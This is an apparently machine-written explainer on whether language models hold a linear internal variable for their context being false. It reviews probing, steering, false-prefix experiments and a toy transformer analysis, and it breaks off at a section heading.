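# Whether language models hold a simple internal representation that their context is false

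## What it would mean for a model to represent that its context is false

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, which mixes accurate text with error, fiction and deliberate falsehood. The text available to the model when it makes a prediction is its *context window*, and people and programs can put anything there. An encyclopedia article and a conspiracy website continue in different ways, so a model should predict better if it distinguishes between them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, have offered several accounts of whether models represent this difference and in what form.

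Take a context window that holds these three lines:

```
1 + 3 = 7
8 + 2 = 5
5 + 6 =
```

Two of the sums are wrong and the third is unfinished. They come from *Early Results: Do LLMs complete false equations with false equations?*, a blog experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 completed such prompts wrongly in at most 38 of 100 trials. By the last equals sign the model has read a *false context*, meaning a context window in which most of the factual claims are false. The hypothesis is that the model now has a simple internal quantity, a *falsity variable*, whose value depends on whether the context as a whole is false. False sums, false capitals and false medical advice would all shift the model's internal state in the same fixed direction, and the size of the shift would affect what the model predicts next. A model could also write a wrong third sum without a falsity variable, for instance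 by copying the look of the first two lines. No published experiment appears to test the hypothesis in exactly this form. Most of the evidence supports related but different claims, so it matters which claim each result supports.

If a falsity variable exists, a monitor could read it while a model runs and flag when the model represents its input as false, for example after reading a doctored document. The variable would also help distinguish a model that lacks the right answer from one that has it but answers wrongly because the context invites it to. Errors of the second kind can be very common. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly with an empty context and 11.8% after an "opposite day" prompt, a drop plainly not caused by ignorance. However, an opposite-day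 prompt tells the model that answers should be reversed, whereas the false sums are presented without any such instruction.

Researchers who can't read a model's internal state have to infer what it believes from circumstantial evidence. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, counts a statement as a knowing falsehood only if the model believes it is false in that context, and acknowledges that belief is hard to establish in general. It accepts evidence in the context, the model's answer to a neutral question, or a training history in which the model could not have done well without learning the fact. An internal falsity variable that researchers could read would add a source of evidence that does not depend on what the model writes.

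### Tokens, layers and directions

A model splits text into *tokens*, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer includes an attention step that brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. In another of the book's examples, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

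Researchers call the vector at a token position the *residual stream*, because each layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the model in *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A twenty-token prompt therefore produces 640 vectors, called *activations*, one per token after each layer.

An activation is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space, and a model represents a concept linearly if the position of its activations along some direction tracks the concept. A direction can combine all the axes, so no single axis has to correspond to a concept. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) gives some reason to look at directions rather than sizes. It reports that as a model processes correct and incorrect answers, the two paths through activation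 space stay almost equal in length while the angle between them widens. The effect appears only in models with at least 1.6 billion parameters, and methods that probe a single layer miss it.

For the false sums, the natural place to look is the activation at the last equals sign. The third sum has no answer yet, so it is neither true nor false, and any sign of falsity in that activation must come from the lines above.

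### Four things a model might represent

"The model represents falsehood" could mean that the model represents that one statement is false, that statements in the context tend to be false, that a passage conflicts with an earlier source, or that the situation the text describes isn't real. Each of the following texts has only one of these properties.

| Text in the context window | Last statement is false | Context as a whole is false | Last statement contradicts an earlier source | Situation is fabricated |
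|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine correct sums, then 8 + 2 = 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Nine wrong sums, then 2 + 2 = 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| A news report with one wrong date, then a summary with the right date | no | no | yes | no |
| Emails invented for a test, with every checkable fact correct | no | no | no | yes |

Most of the existing work concerns single statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family isolated sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and found that the activations for true and false sentences separate along a direction. To find where the model stores this information, they asked it to label sentences TRUE or FALSE. They then copied activations, one at a time, from a run on a true sentence, which places Toronto in Canada, into a run on a false one, which places Chicago there, and recorded how far the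 answer moved towards TRUE. The influential activations included those over the last word of the sentence and its closing punctuation. A model could have such a truth direction without keeping a running record of how much falsehood it has read. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) examines how preceding text can alter the way a model represents the truth of a single statement. If activations shift along a truth direction after false text, this effect might be the cause, and the model might have no separate variable for the context.

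The hypothesis concerns the context as a whole. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives its closest formal statement, using small models trained on an artificial language. Each sequence has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. A hidden coin flip, T, makes both attributes correct (T = 1) or both random (T = 0). T is therefore a falsity variable in the exact sense. A model that works out T from the first pair can predict the last token better, so training rewards it for carrying T forward. However, only one complete statement precedes the prediction, so the set-up cannot distinguish representing that the first statement was false from representing that the context is false.

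*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes more broadly that a model infers from the context whether the text comes from a truthful or an untruthful kind of author, and represents that persona in its activations. The paper leaves open whether the persona tracks truth itself or surface features that tend to accompany it, such as a formal style. A persona variable might therefore change when a text's tone changes but its facts stay the same, whereas a falsity variable should not.

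Contradicting a source is different again, because detecting it requires no knowledge of the world. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can separate the parts of a news summary that the original article supports from the parts it does not. Using activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On a synthetic set of contradictions, the model's best layers gave 0.70. Even a perfect score on this task would not explain the false sums, because they contain no source to contradict.

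The idea that a model might represent a whole situation as made up is so far closer to conjecture. *Research report: incorrectness cascades (corrected)* quotes the blogger Cleo Nardo, who suggested that a prompt with sufficiently unrealistic narration ("Jane has 9000 IQ") leads a model to treat the narration as unreliable. Fabricated material also makes measurement harder, because claims about, for example, the staff of an invented company are not clearly true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared classifiers across 16 models and found that many classifiers confidently label statements that are neither true nor false as one or the other.

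Evidence about single statements, sources and invented situations is still relevant to the hypothesis. A model that could not tell whether individual sums are wrong would have little to build a falsity variable from. Such evidence can show that a model has the information it would need for this variable, but not whether it combines that information into one quantity for the whole context.

### What would count as simple

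A model's activations contain a great deal of information about its prompt, so the hypothesis means little without a testable definition of "simple". One requirement is that the representation be low-dimensional, ideally a single direction, though work on related questions suggests allowing a few more. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined how 11 models represent the correctness of an answer and found that at most five dimensions play a causal role. Bürger and colleagues had earlier needed two dimensions to capture the truth of both plain and negated statements. A representation that uses five dimensions out of several thousand would still be simple, but one that needs a separate direction for each subject would not.

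A *linear probe* must also be able to read the variable. This is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The restriction matters because a more powerful classifier could learn to do the arithmetic itself from activations that encode only the digits 1, 3 and 7. Its success would then not show whether the model had registered an error.

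The direction has to be the same across subjects, so that a probe trained only on sums can identify false statements about geography without being refitted. The model also has to use the direction. If an experimenter changes the value along that direction but leaves the text alone, the model's predictions should change as they would if the context had changed from true to false.

### Reading a direction and testing its use

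The simplest way to look for a direction is to subtract one average from another. Collect activations from false contexts and from true ones and set

v = (mean activation on false contexts) − (mean activation on true contexts).

The score of a new activation x is the dot product v·x, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two false contexts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two true contexts give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and their difference is v = (3, 1). The false contexts score 10 and 18, and the true ones score 2 and 6. The two means score 14 and 4, so a sensible threshold is 9, halfway between them. A new activation (3, 2) scores 11 and falls on the false side, while (1, 4) scores 7 and falls on the true side even though its second number is larger than any in the sample.

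Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe, though they subtract false from true instead of true from false. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts its weights step by step until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If another feature, such as topic, partly overlaps with the direction of interest, logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel the overlap. The resulting probe can classify very accurately but point in a different direction from the one the model uses.

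A good score from either probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that any later layer uses it. To test whether later layers do, researchers change the activations during a run and watch the output. *Steering* means adding a vector to the activations. In the two-number example, adding v to the average true activation (1, 1) gives the average false one, (4, 2). *Ablation* means removing a component. In the same example, removing the part of each activation that lies along v moves both averages to (−0.2, 0.6), so a probe along v can no longer distinguish them. With the false sums, researchers would hope that subtracting or ablating v at the last equals sign makes the answer 11 more probable.

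Marks and Tegmark showed that how accurately a probe classifies statements as true or false can be a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model's responses. They built probes for the truth of single statements, added or subtracted the probe directions inside the model, and measured what share of the gap between its responses to false and true statements this closed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes built from sentences about cities and tested on Spanish–English translations, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although the two classified the translations about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the large difference does not hold in every model.

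A strong effect on the output also doesn't establish what a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also built probes from non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were poor at telling true statements from false ones across their datasets, yet the mass-mean version scored 0.70 in the same intervention on the 13B model. This is probably because true translations are also much more predictable than false ones (the correlation was 0.95). The false sums have the same flaw, since "1 + 3 = 7" is improbable as well as wrong. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) addresses this by filling the context with wrong answers until another wrong answer is more likely than the right one, so that a probe for truth and a probe for likelihood must give different results. It also tests whether probes track the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and many probes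 failed to detect false statements from characters who reject the facts.

The choice of probe is also unsettled. Mass-mean directions had the larger effect in seven of the eight conditions that Marks and Tegmark compared, all within one model family. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* pooled 48 combinations of model and dataset and found that the mean-difference direction had the weakest causal effect of the probes it tested. Subtracting averages takes little compute and is easy to check, so it is a good first attempt. But if steering along the resulting direction does nothing, the model may still be using a different one.

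## How false text in a prompt leads to false answers

Training rewards a language model for imitating text well, whether or not the text is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore concluded, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, that a model should be more likely to predict false text after reading false text. Their main aim was to read the right answer from a model's activations even when its output was wrong, so they needed a way to make it answer wrongly.

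### An early test that most models resisted

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, turning every task into a choice between two answers. To mislead the models, they put other questions with incorrect answers before each question. Most of the models were robust to this false prefix, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%.

That robustness is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the models were already close to chance. Without any prefix, GPT-J scored 56.0% and T5 scored 58.8% on tasks where guessing gives 50%. The fall in UnifiedQA's accuracy is also hard to interpret, because Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect. Accuracy may therefore have dropped because the prompt was unlike the model's training data. A test of false context needs a control prompt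 of the same form that contains true statements.

Their method for reading the right answer is called Contrast-Consistent Search. It pairs each question with the answer "Yes" and then with the answer "No", and fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. The fitting uses no labels. It looks for the probe that minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. A probe could satisfy that term by always giving 0.5 and 0.5, but the second term would then cost it 0.25 per question. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01.

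On UnifiedQA, the probe scored 82.1% without the false prefix and 83.8% with it when it used activations from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the prompt. When Burns and colleagues used activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the model's own accuracy did. The encoder still held the information needed to answer correctly, and something closer to the output went wrong. This would fit the idea that late layers copy the pattern of the prompt. It is little evidence for or against a falsity variable, because the probe measured whether an answer to the current question was true, and nobody looked for a record of the earlier false answers.

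### False sums and wrong answers

In 2023 Robert Huben, who blogs as Robert_AIZI, tested the remark on stronger models. His first experiment used false sums such as 1 + 3 = 7 and 8 + 2 = 5. To make each one, he drew four digits from 1 to 9, wrote the first two as a sum and gave the total of the other two as the answer, redrawing if the result was true. He then had GPT-4 complete one more sum after reading between 0 and 1,024 false ones, with 100 different prompts for each number of false sums.

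GPT-4's error rate never passed 38% and did not rise steadily as the list grew. This is surprising if Burns and colleagues' reasoning is right, because anyone who has read a thousand false sums in a row should be almost certain that the next will be false too.

With two false sums in the prompt, GPT-4 began to comment on the list instead of giving a number in 8 of 100 replies (for example, "This sequence does not follow"). It could evidently detect that something was wrong with the sums, at least sometimes, yet it still usually completed the next one correctly. A low error rate therefore doesn't rule out a falsity variable, because a model might represent its context as false without answering falsely.

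Huben's next experiment used GPT-3.5 and everyday facts. Each question offered two words, as in "Apples are (red/blue)", and the prompt contained 0 to 10 earlier questions that the assistant had answered wrongly. Huben also tested ten versions of the instructions at the top of the prompt. For each combination of instructions and number of wrong answers above zero, Huben ran 100 random selections of questions.

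Under seven of the ten instructions, the error rate hardly changed for the first two wrong answers in the prompt, then rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional one, to roughly 70% after ten. One of the seven told the model that it always answers correctly, with no visible effect. When the model was told to be consistent with its previous answers, errors passed 90% by the fourth wrong answer. Errors reached about 90% after two wrong answers when the model was told to choose between being a "Luigi", who is always right, and a "Waluigi", who is always wrong. An instruction to answer incorrectly kept errors above 95% throughout.

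To test Cleo Nardo's suggestion about unrealistic narration, Huben had four of the instructions describe the model as having an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000. If the suggestion were right, wrong answers should have had more effect at the higher IQs, but Huben found no statistically significant difference in how fast the errors rose.

These results are much stronger evidence for the behaviour Burns and colleagues predicted than their own test was. The questions differed, so GPT-3.5 could not have produced its errors by repeating an earlier answer. For example, "blue" does not answer "Deserts are (dry/wet)". However, it could have picked up a rule that doesn't involve truth, such as choosing whichever word is less closely associated with the question. Huben also didn't run matching prompts with ten correct answers, although those seem unlikely to push the error rate to 70%.

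### The same falsehoods from a different speaker

Huben first got nearly the opposite result because of a programming mistake. Chat models receive text as a series of messages, each labeled by source. The system label marks instructions from whoever set up the model, the user label marks what a person typed, and the assistant label marks the model's own earlier replies. Huben's program labeled the incorrect answers as system messages.

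Huben's first write-up, *Research Report*, reports that GPT-3.5's error rate in that run never passed 14%, even after ten wrong answers, except with the prompt that asked for incorrect answers. When Huben corrected the label, the error rate after ten wrong answers rose to about 70% or more.

The two runs used the same kind of question and the same kind of false answer, but differed in who appeared to have given the answers. The simplest version of the hypothesis cannot explain why one run produced so many more errors, because a falsity variable that depended only on how much of the context is false would have had about the same value in both. Who made the false statements may matter more than how many there are. A modified version of the hypothesis could still hold, in which the model keeps a separate estimate for each speaker, or keeps one estimate for the whole context but uses it only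 when predicting a speaker who has already said false things.

Alternatively, the odd format may have disrupted the model's behaviour in other ways, since answers to users' questions don't normally arrive as system messages. In the faulty run, 333 of 10,650 replies did not have the required form, compared with 12 after the correction. More than a third of the 333 came from the prompt about Luigi and Waluigi, often because the model announced which character it was playing.

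GPT-4 may also have resisted the false sums partly because they had no speaker labels. The sums formed one running text, so nothing in the prompt marked the errors as the model's own.

Before finding the mistake, Huben thought word association might explain the low error rate. In "Deserts are (dry/wet)", "dry" is much closer in meaning to "deserts", so the model might favour the right answer whatever came before. *Study 1b Pre-registration* set out a test in which the model would label statements such as "apples are blue" as True or False, since neither label has any special association with apples. The design is also good for testing the falsity hypothesis, because a model can only be consistently wrong if it works out which statements are true and then reverses the labels. Huben ran the study and reported that the model stayed accurate, but the data came from the same faulty code, and Huben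 retracted the study. Word association can't have been the main reason for the low error rate, because the corrected run kept the two-word format and errors still reached 70%.

*Research Report* also suggested letting the model write longer replies, in which it might reason that its previous answers were wrong and so it should continue to give wrong ones. A model that did this would be explicitly treating its context as false. But this written reasoning would not show that a simple variable inside the model also makes it treat its context as false.

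Later studies agree that the source of a statement matters but disagree on which source has more influence. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models for a yes or no on controversial claims, then showed them the opposite of their usual view. Responses switched to that view 28% of the time when it appeared as the assistant's own earlier reply and 18% of the time when it appeared as the user's opinion. The user had more influence on coding problems, where one incorrect suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by 45% on average, while five earlier mistakes by the assistant lowered it by 36%.

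Models' accuracy can also depend on whether a false belief is stated in the first or third person. IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* describes tests of whether models can handle other people's false beliefs. Newer models were right 95% of the time when the prompt attributed the false belief to someone else ("James believes x"), but only 62% when the user stated it as their own ("I believe x").

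### Wrong answers as evidence about the speaker

If the speaker matters, a model may be using earlier answers to infer what kind of speaker to imitate. Bayes' rule gives the rate at which this inference should proceed. Suppose the speaker is either reliable and gets 2% of questions wrong, or unreliable and gets 95% wrong. Unreliable speakers are rare, so the starting odds that the speaker is unreliable are 1 to 10,000.

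An unreliable speaker is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5 times as likely to give a wrong answer as a reliable one, so each wrong answer multiplies the odds by 47.5. After n wrong answers in a row,

odds = 47.5ⁿ / 10,000

and the probability p of the unreliable speaker is odds / (1 + odds). The chance that the next answer is wrong is then 0.95p + 0.02(1 − p).

Almost all of the change happens with the second and third wrong answers. After one wrong answer, the odds are only about 1 in 210 and the predicted error rate is 2.4%. After two, the odds are 0.23 to 1, p is 0.18 and the predicted error rate is 19%. After three, the odds are 10.7 to 1 and the predicted error rate is 87%.

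GPT-3.5's error rate rose more gradually under most of Huben's instructions. It passed 10% only after three or more wrong answers in the prompt and was still rising at ten. Changing the prior odds doesn't account for this, because it moves the predicted jump to an earlier or later answer without making it much more gradual.

The observed curve is easier to match if each new wrong answer counts for less than the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build this into a Bayesian model of how examples in a prompt change behaviour. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum:

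log odds = log prior odds + weight of the evidence

If each example counts fully, the evidence grows in proportion to N, the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues instead let it grow in proportion to N raised to a power smaller than 1. The table applies this to the two speakers with a power of 0.42, which puts the error rate after ten wrong answers close to Huben's 70%.

| Wrong answers so far | Predicted error rate, full weight | Predicted error rate, discounted evidence |
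|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 3 | 87% | 6% |
| 4 | 95% | 10% |
| 7 | 95% | 38% |
| 10 | 95% | 69% |

The discounted version reproduces the flat start and slow climb, but it curves upwards more than Huben's roughly straight line. Since the power was a free choice, the match is only mildly encouraging. Huben's other prompts are easier to fit. Telling the model to be either a Luigi or a Waluigi plausibly raises the prior odds to about 1 to 1. A single wrong answer, counted at full weight, then raises the predicted error rate to 93%.

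Bigelow and colleagues have better evidence for the general form. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a particular character would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The model's behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Their formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. Steering the model along a direction for the character had the same effect as changing the prior odds, so a steered model needed fewer or more examples before it switched.

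None of the characters was defined by saying false things. The closest case is another task that swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, so that every example was wrong by the ordinary meaning of the words. The formula also describes only the output. A mechanism that copies earlier examples more strongly as they accumulate could produce a similar curve without representing a speaker.

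Huben had in mind simulator theory, which comes from the pseudonymous writer Janus. It treats a language model as a mixture of the processes that might have written the text so far, such as a novelist, a politician giving a speech or a program printing an error message. The model uses the context as evidence about which process is at work and continues the text accordingly. Nardo concluded from this that one bad line could lock the model into bad behaviour permanently. A badly behaved character may pretend to be a good one, so good behaviour is no evidence against it, but only the bad character would lapse. The two speakers above lack this asymmetry, because a right answer divides the odds that the speaker is the unreliable one by about 20 (0.98 / 0.05). The slow rise in most of Huben's runs is also hard to reconcile with a collapse after one line.

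Huben presented the corrected data as support for simulator theory, but commenters on the post were not convinced. One pointed out that ordinary thinking about machine learning leads to the same predictions here. Another objected that GPT-3.5 had been heavily fine-tuned as an assistant, and wanted to see the experiment on a model without that fine-tuning. A third asked whether a model would stop being a simulator if further training removed the effect, in effect asking what could count against the theory. Huben agreed that the headline had claimed too much and that several other explanations fit the data.

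### How newer models respond to mistakes

Researchers call it hallucination snowballing when a model makes one false statement and then makes more to go with it. The later statements may simply support the first, as when a model gives a wrong answer and then invents reasons for it. To show that errors cause unrelated errors, an experiment has to control the earlier text and check a later step whose correct answer doesn't depend on that text.

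In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They marked a turn correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

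Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. Like Burns and colleagues, they suggest that training a model to predict likely text makes it more likely to make errors after earlier errors. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning.

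The mixture of right and wrong replies makes this a better test of the two-speaker picture than Huben's prompts, where every earlier answer was wrong. Under that picture, with the error rates used above, a model would be almost certain which speaker it had after a hundred turns. If fewer than about 44% of the replies were wrong, it would infer the reliable speaker and its error rate would stay near 2%. Above that share, its error rate would jump to 95%. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as they added errors, which looks more like a model estimating how error-prone the speaker is than one choosing between two types. A falsity variable that fits this behaviour would have to take a range of values.

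The running-total task requires almost no knowledge of the world, since a wrong total conflicts with the dictionary and the previous total in the prompt. Its difficulty also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could maintain a counter that goes up by one at each step under conditions where they fail to maintain the running total. It attributes the difference to the extra work of a lookup and a two-digit addition.

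Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not affect models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such mistakes might therefore matter mainly when a model has to answer at once, with no chance to redo the calculation.

*Pigeonholing* shows that current models can still be misled by what is in their context. Nam and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. On problems about the geometry of shapes, an incorrect answer in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 39% if the user suggested it and 37% if it appeared in the assistant's earlier replies. All three models got worse.

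The errors in *Pigeonholing* differ in kind from Huben's, however. The wrong answer in the prompt was an answer to the same question the model had to solve, so the model could go wrong just by repeating it, and most of the errors were such repetitions. In one experiment, Nam and colleagues gave seven smaller models difficult science questions with four options and inserted a randomly chosen wrong option as the assistant's earlier answer. A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would match the inserted one in a third of its errors. With two repetitions of the inserted answer, the models matched it in 45% to 87% of their errors, depending on the model, and with ten repetitions, in 75% to 99%.

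A falsity variable would make wrong answers more likely without favouring any particular one. In *Pigeonholing*, the models' answers were concentrated on the option inserted in the prompt, which points to copying. The models also settled on a narrower set of answers when the one in the prompt was correct, which points the same way. The paper is good evidence that wrong answers in the prompt do harm, but not that their falsity is the cause.

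Training can greatly reduce the harm from false text in a prompt. Nam and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and put artificial mistakes in some of the prompts. When a misleading prompt contained errors from the assistant, these models were 43% more accurate than models given the same training without the mistakes. When the errors came from the user, they were 60% more accurate. The benefit carried over to some datasets the models had not trained on. A model that has learned to ignore mistakes might still represent them internally, so correct answers from a newer model after false text would not show whether it represents the text as false.

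Accuracy scores also miss some of what models do with false statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that language models respond to factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively. Some of the replies it examines both affirm a false statement and indirectly push back on it, so neither "right" nor "wrong" describes them well.

If a model tracks whether its context is false with a single variable, a false context about one subject should make it less accurate about others. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports accuracy figures that allow a rough check. After a conversation about chakras, the energy centres that some spiritual traditions locate in the body, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, from 90.0% to 63.3% on questions about the model's own identity, and from 99.0% to 95.0% on general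 facts. The conversation affected answers on other subjects, but very unevenly. If any false context changed a variable that affects every later answer, accuracy on general facts should have fallen further, although a conversation on one doubtful subject is a milder test than a long run of plain errors about many.

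## The view that models track falsity with one simple variable

Pretraining text doesn't come with labels showing which statements are false. If a language model learns to represent falsity anyway, the most likely reason is that doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues build their account on this idea, proposing the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* that in ordinary text true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the hoax claim as false can therefore give the flat-Earth claim a higher probability.

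Take two claims from the same text, and let F₁ and F₂ be the events that the first and the second are false. The hypothesis is that

P(F₂ | F₁) > P(F₂)

If falsehoods occurred at random, the two sides would be equal, and knowing whether one claim is true would not help predict whether the next one is.

### How much a model gains

The gain is easy to calculate for the four-token sequences that Ravfogel and colleagues use, in which one coin flip makes both attributes correct or both random. This is the strongest clustering possible, because the same flip determines both claims. A sequence might be "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British", with each phrase treated as one token. Here g(x) is the correct attribute of a subject x, and ρ is the probability that a sequence is true.

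Suppose there are 100 attributes and 80% of sequences are true. A model that ignores the first claim should give the correct second attribute a probability of 80.2% (the extra 0.2% is for random draws that happen to be right) and each wrong attribute 0.2%. A model that knows the first claim was false should give all 100 attributes 1% each. The usual measure of a model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, here in bits:

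| Average error on the second attribute | True sequences | False sequences | All sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the first claim | 0.32 | 8.88 | 2.03 |
| Model knows whether the first claim was false | 0 | 6.64 | 1.33 |
| Gain | 0.32 | 2.24 | 0.70 |

Most of the gain per sequence comes when the text is false, because the ignorant model is then confidently wrong. As the number of attributes grows, the average gain approaches the entropy of the coin flip,

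H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is largest, at one bit, when half of the sequences are true. When 99% are true, it is only 0.08 bits.

A model might use one variable for falsity in every subject because it would then have less to learn. With separate variables for geography and medicine, it would have to learn separately how each should affect later predictions, and a false claim about a capital city would not raise the probability it assigns to a false claim about a drug. With one shared variable, any error the model detects can affect any later prediction. However, this only helps if sources that are wrong about geography also tend to be wrong about medicine.

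### How a one-layer model detects a false claim

Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a very small transformer can learn such a variable. It has a single attention layer with one head, followed by normalisation, which rescales every vector to a fixed length. Unlike ordinary transformers, it has no feed-forward layers. In the version they analysed mathematically, every token has its own axis on the input side and another on the output side, where the model builds its prediction. Attention gives equal weight to all tokens so far.

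Before attention averages the tokens, a matrix W transforms each of them. Leaving aside some terms for position, training gives W this form:

```
W in(x) = −α₁ in(x) + β₁ out(g(x))
W in(y) =  α₂ in(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ out(y)
```

Here, in( ) and out( ) are the input and output axes, g⁻¹(y) is the subject for which y would be correct, and all four coefficients are positive. A subject such as France therefore adds the expected answer, Paris, and subtracts itself. An attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself.

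If the text gives Paris as the capital of France, the contributions cancel because Paris, the expected capital, is both added and subtracted, and so is France. If the text gives Rome, nothing cancels, and the sum adds Paris and Italy and subtracts Rome and France. For any positive coefficients, the squared length of the sum is greater for a false claim by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

The effect on the next prediction is easiest to see with numbers. Set all four coefficients to 3, so that averaging over three tokens turns each of them into 1, and ignore the position terms in W. At "Churchill's nationality", the vector just before normalisation is then:

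```
after Paris:  position 1, British 1
after Rome:   position 1, British 1, Paris 1, Rome −1, Italy 1, France −1
```

The position entry only marks the third place in the sequence. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, √2 after Paris and √6 after Rome, so the entry for "British" becomes 0.71 and 0.41 respectively. In a version with 20 subjects, the model multiplies these entries by about 9.1 before turning them into probabilities. "British" then gets a probability of 94% after the true claim and 35% after the false one.

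The position entry also lets a linear probe tell the two cases apart. Before normalisation the entry is 1 in both cases, and afterwards it is 0.71 in one and 0.41 in the other, whichever country or person the text mentions. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, at the first attribute, no linear probe can separate true from false sequences in this model without normalisation, but that with normalisation a probe can do so from the position entry alone. In this toy model, then, the variable is one direction, is the same for every subject, and accompanies a change in the model's predictions.

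The model becomes less certain after a false claim, but its prediction is still far from ideal. Ideally, it would give every attribute the same probability, but "Paris" also gets 35% in the example because the expected answer to the earlier question is still in the vector. The theorem shows the same tie between the two correct answers in general.

### Two phases of training

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of the model, including its attention and token vectors. They used 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and made 99% of the sequences true. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. At that stage, it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first claim was false.

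A linear probe at the second subject began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. The change was abrupt, and the model's confidence after false claims fell at about the same time. It makes sense that memorisation came first, because a model that has not learned that Paris is the capital of France cannot detect that Rome is wrong.

The variable also needed some room. Models whose vectors had only 32 numbers never developed a readable signal. With 64 or more, the probe's final AUC at the second subject was between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the number of facts. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.)

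Changing the share of true sequences directly tests whether the signal depends on the training incentive. The signal took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when 99.9% of sequences were true and tracking falsity reduced loss by an average of only 0.011 bits per sequence. It did not appear when every sequence was true and tracking falsity could not reduce loss.

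That fits the incentive argument well, but in the version with fixed, equal attention, the separation appeared even when the training data contained no false sequences. A model can thus come to compare expected with observed attributes as a by-product of learning facts. When the model instead learned where to attend and saw only true text, it learned to attend to the current subject and ignore the earlier pair. The incentive may therefore matter mainly because it makes earlier claims useful to attend to.

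Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people were born or which languages they speak. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, and trained small transformers, this time with feed-forward layers. The models again memorised facts before the linear signal appeared, and by the end of training a probe separated true from false almost perfectly. But each model saw only one kind of fact, so the result doesn't show whether one direction would work for several kinds.

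### What pretrained models show

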